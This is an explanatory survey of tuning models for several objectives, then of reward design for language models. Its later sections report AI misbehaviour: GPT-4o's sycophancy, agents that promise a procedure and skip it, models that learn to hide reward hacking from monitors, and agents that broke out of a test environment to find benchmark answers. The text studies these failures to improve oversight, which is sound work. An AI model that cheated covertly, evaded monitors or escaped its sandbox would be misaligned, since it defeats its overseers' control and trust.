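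One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front, where improving one objective means worsening another. Alcarva compared three credit models. The debiased model dominates logistic regression because it has a higher AUC and a higher adverse impact ratio. The neural network has the highest AUC and the lowest ratio, so the front contains the neural network and the debiased model. Some software returns the whole front so that a person can choose a model from it.

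If the software is to return a single model, the developer has to state a preference beforehand. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

minimise w₁ × c₁(λ) + w₂ × c₂(λ)

Suppose Alcarva's lender maximises AUC plus w times the ratio. The neural network's AUC is 0.027 higher and the debiased model's ratio is 0.26 higher, so the lender chooses the neural network if w is below about 0.10 and the debiased model otherwise. The lender therefore has to decide whether raising the ratio by 0.10 is worth more than 0.01 of AUC, and few people have an opinion on that before they see the candidate models.

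A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a search finds three models:

| Model | Error rate | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.00 |

None of these dominates another, yet no weights select B. If the gap counts for less than the error rate, A has the lowest sum, and if it counts for more, C does. A hard constraint can select B:

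minimise c₁(λ), subject to c₂(λ) ≤ ε

With a limit ε of 0.08 on the gap, A is excluded and B has the lower error of the remaining two. But Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) point out a drawback of constraints in *Can Fairness be Automated?*: the search looks for the most accurate model within the limit, so it discards a model just over the limit however good it is otherwise. If the limit later changes, the developer may have to start again. Weerts and colleagues see more value in the whole front, since people often work out what they mean by fairness while comparing real options.

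Desirability functions, which Harrington introduced in 1965, combine limits with trade-offs. For each cost f, the developer names a target A and a limit B:

- d = 1 if f is below A
- d = ((B − f) ÷ (B − A))ˢ if f is between A and B
- d = 0 if f is above B

With s = 1, desirability falls in a straight line from the target to the limit. A larger s makes it fall faster as soon as the cost leaves the target. The overall score is the geometric mean of the R separate ones:

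D = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_R)^(1/R)

The separate scores are multiplied together, so a model that breaches any one limit gets zero overall. With an ordinary average, a strong result elsewhere could hide the breach. Anyone designing a composite score for regulators also has to choose between multiplying and averaging.

### Fairness, simplicity and robustness as objectives

Most fairness objectives measure a gap between groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and its gap is the difference between two groups' rates. The adverse impact ratio is one of those rates divided by the other. Equalised odds requires equal error rates. In lending, this means that applicants who would repay must get loans at the same rate in each group, and so must applicants who would default.

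Ordinary tuning can narrow these gaps considerably. Weerts and colleagues report that Perrone and colleagues tuned standard algorithms under a fairness limit and matched or outperformed algorithms designed for fairness. The strength of the penalty on model complexity mattered most. Cruz and colleagues found that a targeted search could improve fairness measures with a small loss of predictive performance. A firm that has tuned only for accuracy therefore has little basis for claiming that no fairer model exists, which matters where firms are legally expected to search for less discriminatory algorithms.

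Simplicity is harder to define. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, use three fractions:

- features that affect the prediction ÷ all features
- pairs of features that interact ÷ all pairs
- features with a non-monotone effect ÷ all features

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A feature's effect is monotone if raising the feature moves the prediction in only one direction. Lenders often require monotone effects, since it is hard to defend a model that sometimes marks an applicant down for a higher income. Suppose a model uses four of ten features, three of those four all interact with each other, and one has a non-monotone effect. Its scores are 0.40 for features used, 3 ÷ 45 = 0.07 for interacting pairs, and 0.10 for non-monotone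 effects.

The search selects which features the model may use, which may interact and which must have a monotone effect, along with the usual hyperparameters. In benchmarks it found models that rivalled or beat two strong standard methods on both performance and interpretability. Schneider and colleagues caution that a model with low scores can still be complex. A simple model can also be objectionable, such as a credit model that uses only the applicant's postcode.

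For robustness, Karl and colleagues give a simple measure:

| loss on the original data − loss on the same data with noise |

The noise is typically 0.1% to 1% of a feature's range. Adversarial accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of examples that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has made the most damaging change within a size limit. Researchers disagree about whether these measures reflect one property. Laugros and colleagues found that resistance to common disturbances and resistance to attacks were independent, while Gilmer and colleagues argued that the two kinds of failure share a cause. If Laugros and colleagues are right, a developer who tunes for resistance to noise should expect no protection against attacks.

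A model that approves everyone scores perfectly on most of these measures, because it has no gap between groups, uses no features and gives the same output when noise is added to the input. The search therefore has to include accuracy, but the best-scoring models will still be close to useless if the other objectives carry enough weight.

Fairness measures are also noisy, because groups are often small. Suppose a model approves exactly half of each group in the long run. With 100 people from each of two groups in the validation data, the measured gap will still average about 6 percentage points, because chance differences in either direction count as a gap. With four such groups, the gap between the highest and lowest rates will average about 10 points. A search over many models will favour those whose measured gap is small by chance, so Weerts and colleagues warn that a model can meet a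 fairness limit on the validation data but exceed it on the test data. They want the software to tell users when a group is too small to support a conclusion.

### Decisions that a search leaves open

Before any search begins, someone still has to choose which groups to compare and which gap between them to measure. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a formula can capture everything that matters in that choice. A search can equalise false alarm rates by raising the rate for the group that had the lower one, which helps nobody. An employer can equalise interview rates by inviting the least qualified women, who then fail at the next stage. Including accuracy as an objective makes such extreme results unlikely, but milder versions are hard to detect from the scores.

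The search also relies on the data being accurate. If the records are wrong about who offends, as arrest records can be, no calculation on them alone will reveal the error. The remedy may be to collect better data, but a tool that starts from a finished dataset can distract people from doing so.

Other decisions come before or after the model. A town can use machine learning to look for fraud among welfare recipients, or to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Both models could pass the same fairness test but affect residents very differently. A court could reduce the harm of false alarms without changing its model by sending people rated as high-risk to a community programme instead of jail.

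Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that most of these problems also arise when people tune models by hand. Automation adds the risk that a developer will assume software with a fairness setting has chosen the right definition of fairness as well as the best model. The researchers therefore suggest that the software deliberately slow users down, for example with prompts that make them justify their choices. They also note that faster tuning leaves more time for work that only people can do. They conclude that fairness cannot be automated, though parts of the work can.

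The experimental evidence is narrow too. Weerts and colleagues list nine papers on fairness-aware automated machine learning. Each used between one and four datasets, and seven used the same census data on adult incomes. Weerts and colleagues ask researchers who compare search methods on such benchmarks to state clearly that these comparisons are not fairness research.

### Searching for models whose explanations agree

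A feature attribution method assigns each input a share of a prediction, such as how much a house's location raised its predicted price. Developers rarely have correct attributions to compare these with. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025), in *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, therefore use explanation agreement, which is how similarly different methods rank a model's inputs. They call it XAI (explainable AI) consistency. They reason that when different methods highlight the same features, the model has probably learned meaningful patterns rather than accidents of the data.

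They compare three methods, each of which measures a prediction against a baseline input, here a row of zeros:

- Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way.
- DeepLIFT compares the activity of each neuron with its activity on the baseline and passes the differences back through the network to the inputs.
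- KernelSHAP switches features on and off in many combinations and estimates how much each one adds on average, a quantity known in game theory as the Shapley value.

For each method, the researchers average the attributions over all the examples, which gives one number per feature. They then propose three ways to compare the resulting lists:

- For each feature, take the largest difference between any two methods, and add these up.
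- For each feature, take the variance across the methods, and add these up.
- For each pair of methods, take the Spearman rank correlation, and average over the pairs.

The first two are zero when the methods agree perfectly, and a large disagreement about one feature can dominate them. The third considers only the order of the features:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (m × (m² − 1))

where m is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two lists. It equals 1 when the order is the same. The experiments use this third measure.

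Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein used software to tune a neural network that predicted median house values in California from eight features, such as location and the age of the houses. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The network had four hidden layers, and the software varied their size, the length of training, the optimiser and several other settings. Each search began with 20 configurations spread across the possible settings and was limited to 60 evaluations. The software evaluated every configuration twice to reduce the effect of chance.

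The first search minimised mean squared error alone. The second gave error and agreement equal weight in a sum. The third used desirability, with a target of 0.1 and a limit of 0.7 for error, and a target of 1 and a minimum of 0.5 for agreement.

| | Error only | Weighted sum | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, validation | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| Agreement, validation | 0.524 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
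| Error, test | 0.266 | 0.359 | 0.346 |
| Agreement, test | 0.826 | 1.0 | 0.984 |

House values are in units of $100,000, so the square root of the test error gives a typical miss of about $52,000 for the first model, $60,000 for the second and $59,000 for the third.

On the validation data, the desirability formula separates the first and third models sharply. For the model tuned on error alone:

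- error: (0.7 − 0.269) ÷ 0.6 = 0.718
- agreement: (0.524 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.048
- overall: √(0.718 × 0.048) = 0.19

The model tuned on desirability scores 0.722 and 0.968 on the two parts, and 0.84 overall. The errors are almost equal, so nearly all of the difference comes from agreement.

On the test data, the same calculation gives 0.69 and 0.76. Most of the advantage disappears, partly because the desirability model's error rose and partly because the first model's agreement rose from 0.524 on the validation data to 0.826 on the test data. Agreement can change this much because there are only eight features to rank. Moving the top feature to the bottom of one list cuts that list's correlation with an otherwise identical one from 1 to 0.33. On the validation data, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP gave latitude a strong positive effect on price, while DeepLIFT gave it a strong negative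 one. If DeepLIFT ranked latitude last, the other two methods ranked it first, and the rankings were otherwise identical, average agreement would be 0.56, close to the measured 0.524.

The first model's validation score also depends heavily on the chosen minimum. The model's agreement was just above 0.5. With a minimum of 0.53, its desirability would have been zero, and with a minimum of 0, it would have been 0.61.

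Chance in the search also matters. The desirability search found a slightly lower validation error than the search that minimised error alone, so 60 evaluations were too few to find the lowest error available. The desirability model also scores better on the weighted sum than the model that the weighted search chose. The best of a separate sample of 100 configurations spread across the settings had an error of about 0.2, lower than that of any of the three tuned models. Because each search was run once on one dataset, it is hard to tell how much of the higher test error came from pursuing agreement and how much from luck.

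### Perfect agreement from a bad model

A linear model shows how little agreement guarantees. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

With a baseline of zero, all three methods attribute wⱼxⱼ to feature j. In integrated gradients, the gradient is wⱼ at every point between the baseline and the input, and it is multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline, xⱼ. In DeepLIFT, the feature's share of the difference from the baseline is wⱼxⱼ. In KernelSHAP, switching the feature on adds wⱼxⱼ regardless of the other features. The differences and variances are therefore zero, and the rank correlation is 1. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) shows that with the average input as the baseline, the Shapley value is wⱼ times the feature's distance from its average.

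This holds whatever the weights are, even if they are improper or are random numbers that predict nothing. Suppose a credit model gives a weight of −3 to a flag for a mostly Black neighbourhood and 0.5 each to income and savings. Its explanations agree perfectly. In this case they are also correct, so an auditor who reads them will see at once what is wrong with the model. But a search that rewards agreement gives the developer no reason to remove the flag.

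Neural networks can also have high agreement without being useful. In the sample of 100 configurations, every model with an error above 0.5 had agreement of at least 0.75, while the model with the lowest error had agreement of about 0.35. Some of the high-error models may have had high agreement because they were closer to linear. The same could be true of the two jointly tuned models, which trained for 64 and 128 passes through the data, compared with 512 for the model tuned on error alone. A developer could check this by comparing each network's predictions with those of a linear model.

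Averaging the attributions before comparing them can also hide problems. If a feature adds $50,000 to the predicted price of half the houses and subtracts $50,000 from the other half, its average attribution is zero. One of the model's most influential features then ranks as unimportant, and all the methods may agree on this.

Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein state that their measures capture the agreement of explanations, not their correctness. They compare high agreement to the readable coefficients of a linear model, which do not make the model fit the data. They suggest that models combining low error with high agreement may overfit less and perform better on unfamiliar data, because consistent attributions may indicate simpler use of features. This hypothesis was untested as of May 2025, and their own results give it little support. The error of the model tuned on error alone barely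 changed from validation to test data, while the errors of the other two rose by 26% and 30%. However, the test houses came from the same dataset, so these results are weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar data.

In a precursor to this idea, *Explanation-driven model stacking*, Bobek, Mozolewski and Nalepa (2021) combined five classifiers and tuned their weights for several measures of explanation quality, including how similar the classifiers' explanations were. On an artificial dataset of 200 points, increasing the importance of this similarity raised it only from 0.895 to 0.902. They argued that accuracy need not suffer, since the combination preserves the quality of its parts, but the combined models scored between 0.73 and 0.77 while the best single classifier scored 0.82. They too warned that their method does not guarantee correct explanations.

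### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Agreement among methods also doesn't show whether another good model would give the same explanation. Thackshanaramana tested this by training four tree-based models and one logistic regression on 24 datasets from areas such as healthcare, finance and criminal justice. The study compared the models' explanations only on cases where all five made the same prediction, and used Shapley values throughout so that only the model varied.

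The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. On US census income data, the most important features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for a tree-based model, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag one model and pass the other, even though both gave the same answers in the cases compared.

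Thackshanaramana attributes the differences to model class, such as tree or linear, and argues that more data will not remove them. A tree can represent the joint effect of two features, such as education that helps only when combined with experience, while a linear model has to spread that effect over separate weights. The evidence is weaker for neural networks. In a smaller comparison, two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55 with each other and 0.51 with models of other classes, so most of the disagreement existed even within the same class.

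These differences are not necessarily errors in the explanations. Two models can reach the same answer by different calculations, and a good attribution method should then explain them differently. It would be a mistake to read either explanation as the reason why a person is a bad credit risk. For example, logistic regression's score is linear before it is converted to a probability, so different methods agree perfectly on how to explain it, yet in this study its explanations were the least like those of the other models.

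The choice of explanation method can change which model looks best. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026), Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays. For images that all three classified correctly both before and after a final round of training, they measured how much the highlighted areas from before and after that round overlapped. A score of 1 means the highlighted area did not change.

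| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.973 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.936 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.973 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are standard ways of highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 looks most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that a developer who reports stability should either test several methods or limit the claim to one method. They also warn that a vendor could report only the method that makes its model look most stable.

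They describe the three networks as equally capable because all had an AUC above 0.99. But DenseNet201, the one whose stability depended least on the method, misclassified about 64 images in every 1,000, against 27 for each of the others. A hospital that chose it for its steady explanations would get more than twice as many wrong answers as it would with either of the other two. The experiment also did not check whether the highlighted areas were medically relevant.

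### Specification overfitting

Roth and colleagues use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where developers focus so heavily on a specified metric that the underlying requirement or the system's main task suffers. Their survey covers 74 papers, the most cited from each year and field among the 442 they judged relevant in a search of major AI conferences and journals. Robustness was the most common extra property, in 44 papers, followed by fairness in 19.

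Most papers that checked for side effects did so in a limited way. In 42, the check was a second metric of the same general kind, such as another type of attack or another fairness gap. Four examined performance on the main task in detail, for example for the worst-served group, and only two did both. Average accuracy can hide a large loss on rare cases when a small gain on common ones offsets it.

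However, a worse score on one measure does not prove overfitting. Every move along a Pareto front worsens at least one measure, and a lender may knowingly accept slightly more error for a smaller gap between groups. A model is overfitted to a metric when its score improves but the property the metric is meant to measure does not. The higher test error of the jointly tuned housing models therefore doesn't show whether they were overfitted. Testing whether their explanations were more faithful would help, for instance by checking whether removing the highest-ranked features changed the predictions most.

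Developers can make such checks easier by keeping the optimisation target separate from the test. Roth and colleagues distinguish direct optimisation, which uses the metric itself or examples made in the same way, from indirect optimisation, which works on something related. Among the papers that tried to improve a metric, 26 used only direct methods, 27 only indirect ones and nine used both. A higher score is better evidence of trustworthiness after indirect optimisation than after direct optimisation, as in the earlier example of training on varied photographs and testing on blurred ones. Kirk and colleagues similarly built one dataset for improving detectors of hate speech written in emoji and another for testing them.

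But most of the papers gave no advice on using their metrics in development, and much of the advice in the rest was vague or left the decision to experts. Roth and colleagues found only one concrete recommendation, from Pfohl and colleagues, who compared ways of making clinical prediction models fairer. They advise developers to choose the model whose risk estimates are most accurate within each group of patients, to set the threshold for action separately for each group, and to involve the people affected in deciding how to use the predictions.

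## Training language models on measures of honesty and safety

A hyperparameter search scores finished models and keeps the best one. Developers of language models also use scores during training, where each score adjusts the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Repeated many times, this optimises for the measure far more strongly than choosing among a few dozen candidates does. Honesty is also one of the harder properties to measure.

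### How a judgement becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on good responses written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning. The model generates responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and the software adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

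Nobody can rate every response by hand, so developers often train a reward model to predict what people would prefer. They show people pairs of responses and record which one each person picks. The reward model gives each response a number r, and training adjusts these numbers until they fit the recorded choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

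If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The reward model can then rate responses that no person has read.

Developers can also rate responses with a rubric, which is a list of things to check, such as whether a medical answer gives the right dose and states what is uncertain. A second language model marks each response against the list. For code, a program can run tests and count how many pass. OpenAI combines signals from several sources, and their relative weights shape how the trained model behaves.

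Training can fail to capture the intended property, such as honesty, at the first step, when people compare answers. A person who compares two answers about a drug may not know which is correct. If she picks the one that sounds more confident, the reward model learns to score confident-sounding answers higher, and the chatbot learns to sound confident.

### How hard to push

When a chatbot is trained against a reward model, beyond some point its ratings keep rising while its answers get worse. Gao and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have taken an enormous number of labels, so they used a large "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, optimised against these proxies, and checked the results with the gold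 model.

They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance from the original chatbot, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new chatbot gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and then averages over answers. Writing 100 answers and keeping the best one amounts to a divergence of about 3.6. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows the curve:

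R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy reward model and on how much data it learned from. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen here for illustration, the curve gives:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks near d = 4.5 and falls to zero by d = 12.2. A developer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop at the peak.

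Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs of responses, but over-optimisation still occurs. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve describes these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the result is weak evidence for the exact formula. Raters often like long answers, but correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

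Until recently nobody had a clear rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has a true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and limits the divergence to K. However cleverly she uses the data, the average gain in true reward can't exceed:

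σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt.

K limits the gain because a chatbot that stays close to the original can't concentrate on rare, excellent answers. At a divergence of 3.6, it can gain at most 2.7σ, and perfectly selecting the best of 100 answers gains 2.5σ. M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. Even a developer who knew which of those responses was best would gain only what the best of 2M random draws offers, which grows very slowly with M. If every response could answer every prompt, 1,000 comparisons would allow a gain of up to 3.9σ and a million would allow 5.4σ, so a thousand times more data would raise the limit by 38%.

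The budget K should therefore grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks optimising for the proxy's mistakes. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gains, and it still fitted the results when the researchers added noise to the labels.

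The theorem explains why gains level off. Whether true quality then falls depends on the proxy's errors, and Kwa and colleagues showed that the danger comes from rare, very large ones. Aouad and colleagues also cite earlier work in which developers limited the damage by combining several reward models or by rating doubtful responses pessimistically. A larger gap in this research is that researchers treat the gold model's preferences as the truth, so a proxy that rewards flattery looks accurate if the gold model rewards it too.

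### Thumbs up

OpenAI ran into that problem with real users in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and by that Sunday it was clear the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

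OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreement, and the company believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can favour flattery even when neither signal is faulty. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a candid one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on thumbs ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the candid answer scores higher overall as long as thumbs ratings have a weight below 0.6. Above that weight, training steadily favours flattery, though most other answers may keep improving.

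The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI described the problem more broadly, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

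OpenAI's pre-launch checks failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Before a launch, the company gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to please users will probably please them in this trial as well, so the trial was likely to miss much of what the training had missed. The model also did well on the company's other tests, but none of those used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

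Raters who read only a model's words can also reward promises that the model doesn't keep. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open each file individually. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty files in one batch. Under default conditions, none of the six models in the study followed such instructions in any of 60 sessions. Shin argues that this is inevitable when training rewards text without observing behaviour.

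The evidence does not fully support that explanation. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose to about 75%. This shows that the models took the shortcut when it was available, but not that the reward taught them to. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025, and developers who train models to act as agents often reward the results of actions as well as text. The advice to check whether a model followed a procedure by reading the log of its actions is sound either way.

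### What a guess should cost

Factual honesty seems easier to reward, because a question often has a known answer. But a developer still has to decide how to score "I don't know". Under plain accuracy, a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. A model with a 10% chance of guessing somebody's birthday correctly scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Guessing never lowers the score, so training on accuracy teaches the model to guess every time.

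The remedy is to take off points for errors. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error −t ÷ (1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability p then expects to earn the following by answering:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

At p = t this comes to t − t = 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty for an error is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9. Some multiple-choice exams work this way. If each question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, t is 0.2, and a blind guess gains nothing on average.

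No single threshold is right for every use. Someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz can put up with a wrong answer, while a nurse who asks about a dose can't. The threshold can even decide which model ranks first. Take three hypothetical models and 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| Abstained | 12 | 63 | 100 |
| Score, plain accuracy | 70 | 30 | 0 |
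| Score, t = 0.5 | 52 | 23 | 0 |
| Score, t = 0.8 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Score, t = 0.9 | −92 | −33 | 0 |

A wins at low thresholds, B wins at 0.8, and at 0.9 the best of them is C, which never answers anything. (This holds each model's behaviour fixed. A model that had learned to take account of the threshold would answer fewer questions as t rose.)

Testers sometimes report a guessing rate instead. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes one under the name "hallucination rate":

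guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

The guessing rate is the share of a model's incorrect answers and abstentions that are incorrect answers. It is 60% for A, 10% for B and 0% for C. C gets a perfect score because it never answers, so training for a low guessing rate alone would train a model to abstain. The rate is also easy to misread as a measure of how often a model's answers are wrong. A's rate is six times B's, but A's answers are wrong 20% of the time and B's 19%, so a user has about equal reason to doubt an answer from either. B is better at abstaining when it doesn't have the correct answer, but it answers far fewer questions correctly.

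Penalties for errors can cause problems in training too, because a model may learn to stop answering. Early on, it may be right on only 40% of the questions. At t = 0.5, it then scores an average of −0.2 per question if it answers everything and 0 if it abstains from everything. Abstaining every time is an easy way to improve its score, and once it does, it gets no further reward for the answers it could have got right. To avoid this, a developer can start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves. Safety training has a similar problem, since a chatbot can avoid giving dangerous answers by refusing every request.

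The penalty works even when a model's confidence is inaccurate, because it depends on actual errors. If a model is 90% sure of its answers but only 60% of them are right, it loses an average of one point per answer at t = 0.8, so training will push it towards caution. But it will learn this caution on questions whose answers the developer already knows, and it may be less cautious on others.

### Penalising the cheating that gets caught

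Developers know when a model gets a factual question wrong. But for longer tasks, such as writing software, they often have to rely on a monitor, usually another model, to detect cheating, meaning earning the reward without doing the task. An obvious response is to withhold the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) treats this penalty as a form of selection and works out when it favours models whose cheating the monitor misses.

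In his model, a completed task earns 1. Any attempt to cheat costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. The monitor detects overt cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with a lower probability d₂. Under the penalty, detected cheating earns nothing, so the average payoffs are:

- overt cheating: 1 − d₁ − k
- concealed cheating: 1 − d₂ − c − k

Suppose that the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and that both costs are 0.05.

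| | Before the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overt cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Giving up | 0 | 0 |

Concealing cheating is wasted effort before the penalty is introduced, but afterwards it yields twelve times as much reward as cheating openly. On 1,000 tasks that no one could solve honestly, a model that cheated openly on all of them would set off about 900 flags. If it switched entirely to concealed cheating, the developer would see flags fall by two thirds, to about 300, even though the model was still cheating on every task.

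Concealed cheating does better than overt cheating whenever the penalty it avoids, d₁ − d₂, is larger than the disadvantage of concealment, c. In this example, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to make cheating on an unsolvable task worse than giving up. Because concealed cheating is rare at first, the penalty can appear to work for some time before it fails.

The result is more encouraging for tasks that the model can do. Let w be the model's estimate of the chance that a task is unsolvable, and suppose that honest work on a solvable task reduces the reward by 0.20. The average reward for honest work is then 0.80 × (1 − w), which is more than 0.60 when w is below 0.25. The penalty therefore restores honest work when the model's estimated chance that the task can be done is above 75%.

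The developer could also add a penalty on top of the lost reward. If the monitor never flags honest behaviour, a penalty of more than twice the reward makes concealed cheating worse than giving up. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes, the penalty has to exceed 2.4 times the reward, and if the monitor flags honest and concealed episodes equally often, no penalty is large enough. In each case the developer needs to know how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, and she can't learn that from the monitor's own flags.

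This is a model of incentives, and the numbers in the example are invented. Real training may not behave as if each option had a fixed cost. In one experiment that Hochberg cites, a model that lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating still cheated after prolonged training, but its reasoning no longer revealed its intent. He describes this and eight other experiments as qualitatively consistent with the theory, but none measured the costs and detection rates the theory depends on.

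### Removing the reward, or paying for an honest report

Even with the penalty, the model is still rewarded for any cheating that the monitor misses. A developer can instead fix the task so that cheating earns no reward, for example by locking the test files and judging solutions on additional hidden tests. In the example, overt cheating then receives a reward of −0.05 and concealed cheating −0.10, so both are worse than giving up, regardless of what the monitor detects. In March 2025, OpenAI described a training run in which a model found two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all of its programming tasks. The rate of cheating fell sharply after the team fixed each flaw.

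Repair is better where possible, because it doesn't depend on the monitor's accuracy. But developers can only repair flaws they know about, and they often learn about them from a monitor, so the flaws that remain will tend to be the ones the monitor can't detect. Hochberg therefore also recommends auditing training tasks directly.

Unsolvable tasks need a different approach, because honest work on them receives no reward. Such tasks were part of the background to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their shared message board. OpenAI has since said that it will reward models for correctly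 identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Hochberg's model covers payments of this kind. A report that a task can't be solved earns r. The developer checks a share s of the reports and pays nothing for false ones, so a report is worth:

r × (1 − s × (1 − w))

If r is 0.80 and the developer checks half of the reports, the payoffs depend on how likely the model thinks it is that the task is unsolvable:

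| Chance that the task is unsolvable | Honest work | Concealed cheating | Report, half checked | Report, a third checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Reporting is the best choice on a task that is probably unsolvable. In the middle row, concealed cheating is the best choice when half of the reports are checked, but reporting is better when a third are checked. Stricter checks can make cheating the best choice again because they also make it risky to report an honest doubt. With no checks, a report always receives a reward of 0.80, and the model's best choice is to give up on any task it has even the slightest doubt about. The right amount of checking again depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

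The timing of the reward for reports also matters. In simulations where one neural network learned every task, reports often failed to replace concealed cheating when the developer introduced the reward along with the penalty. Rewarding reports from the start of training avoided this in nearly all runs. The failures plausibly occur because the network spends much of its training on solvable tasks, where reports are false and earn little reward, so it learns not to report anything.

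### Keeping a measure out of training

A developer may prefer not to train on a monitor's verdicts if doing so can teach a model to evade the monitor. OpenAI follows this policy for its misalignment monitors, which look for unauthorised or harmful behaviour by its agents. It keeps flagged samples in training and leaves their rewards unchanged. According to Hochberg, the company explains in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that training on the verdicts risks selecting for concealment.

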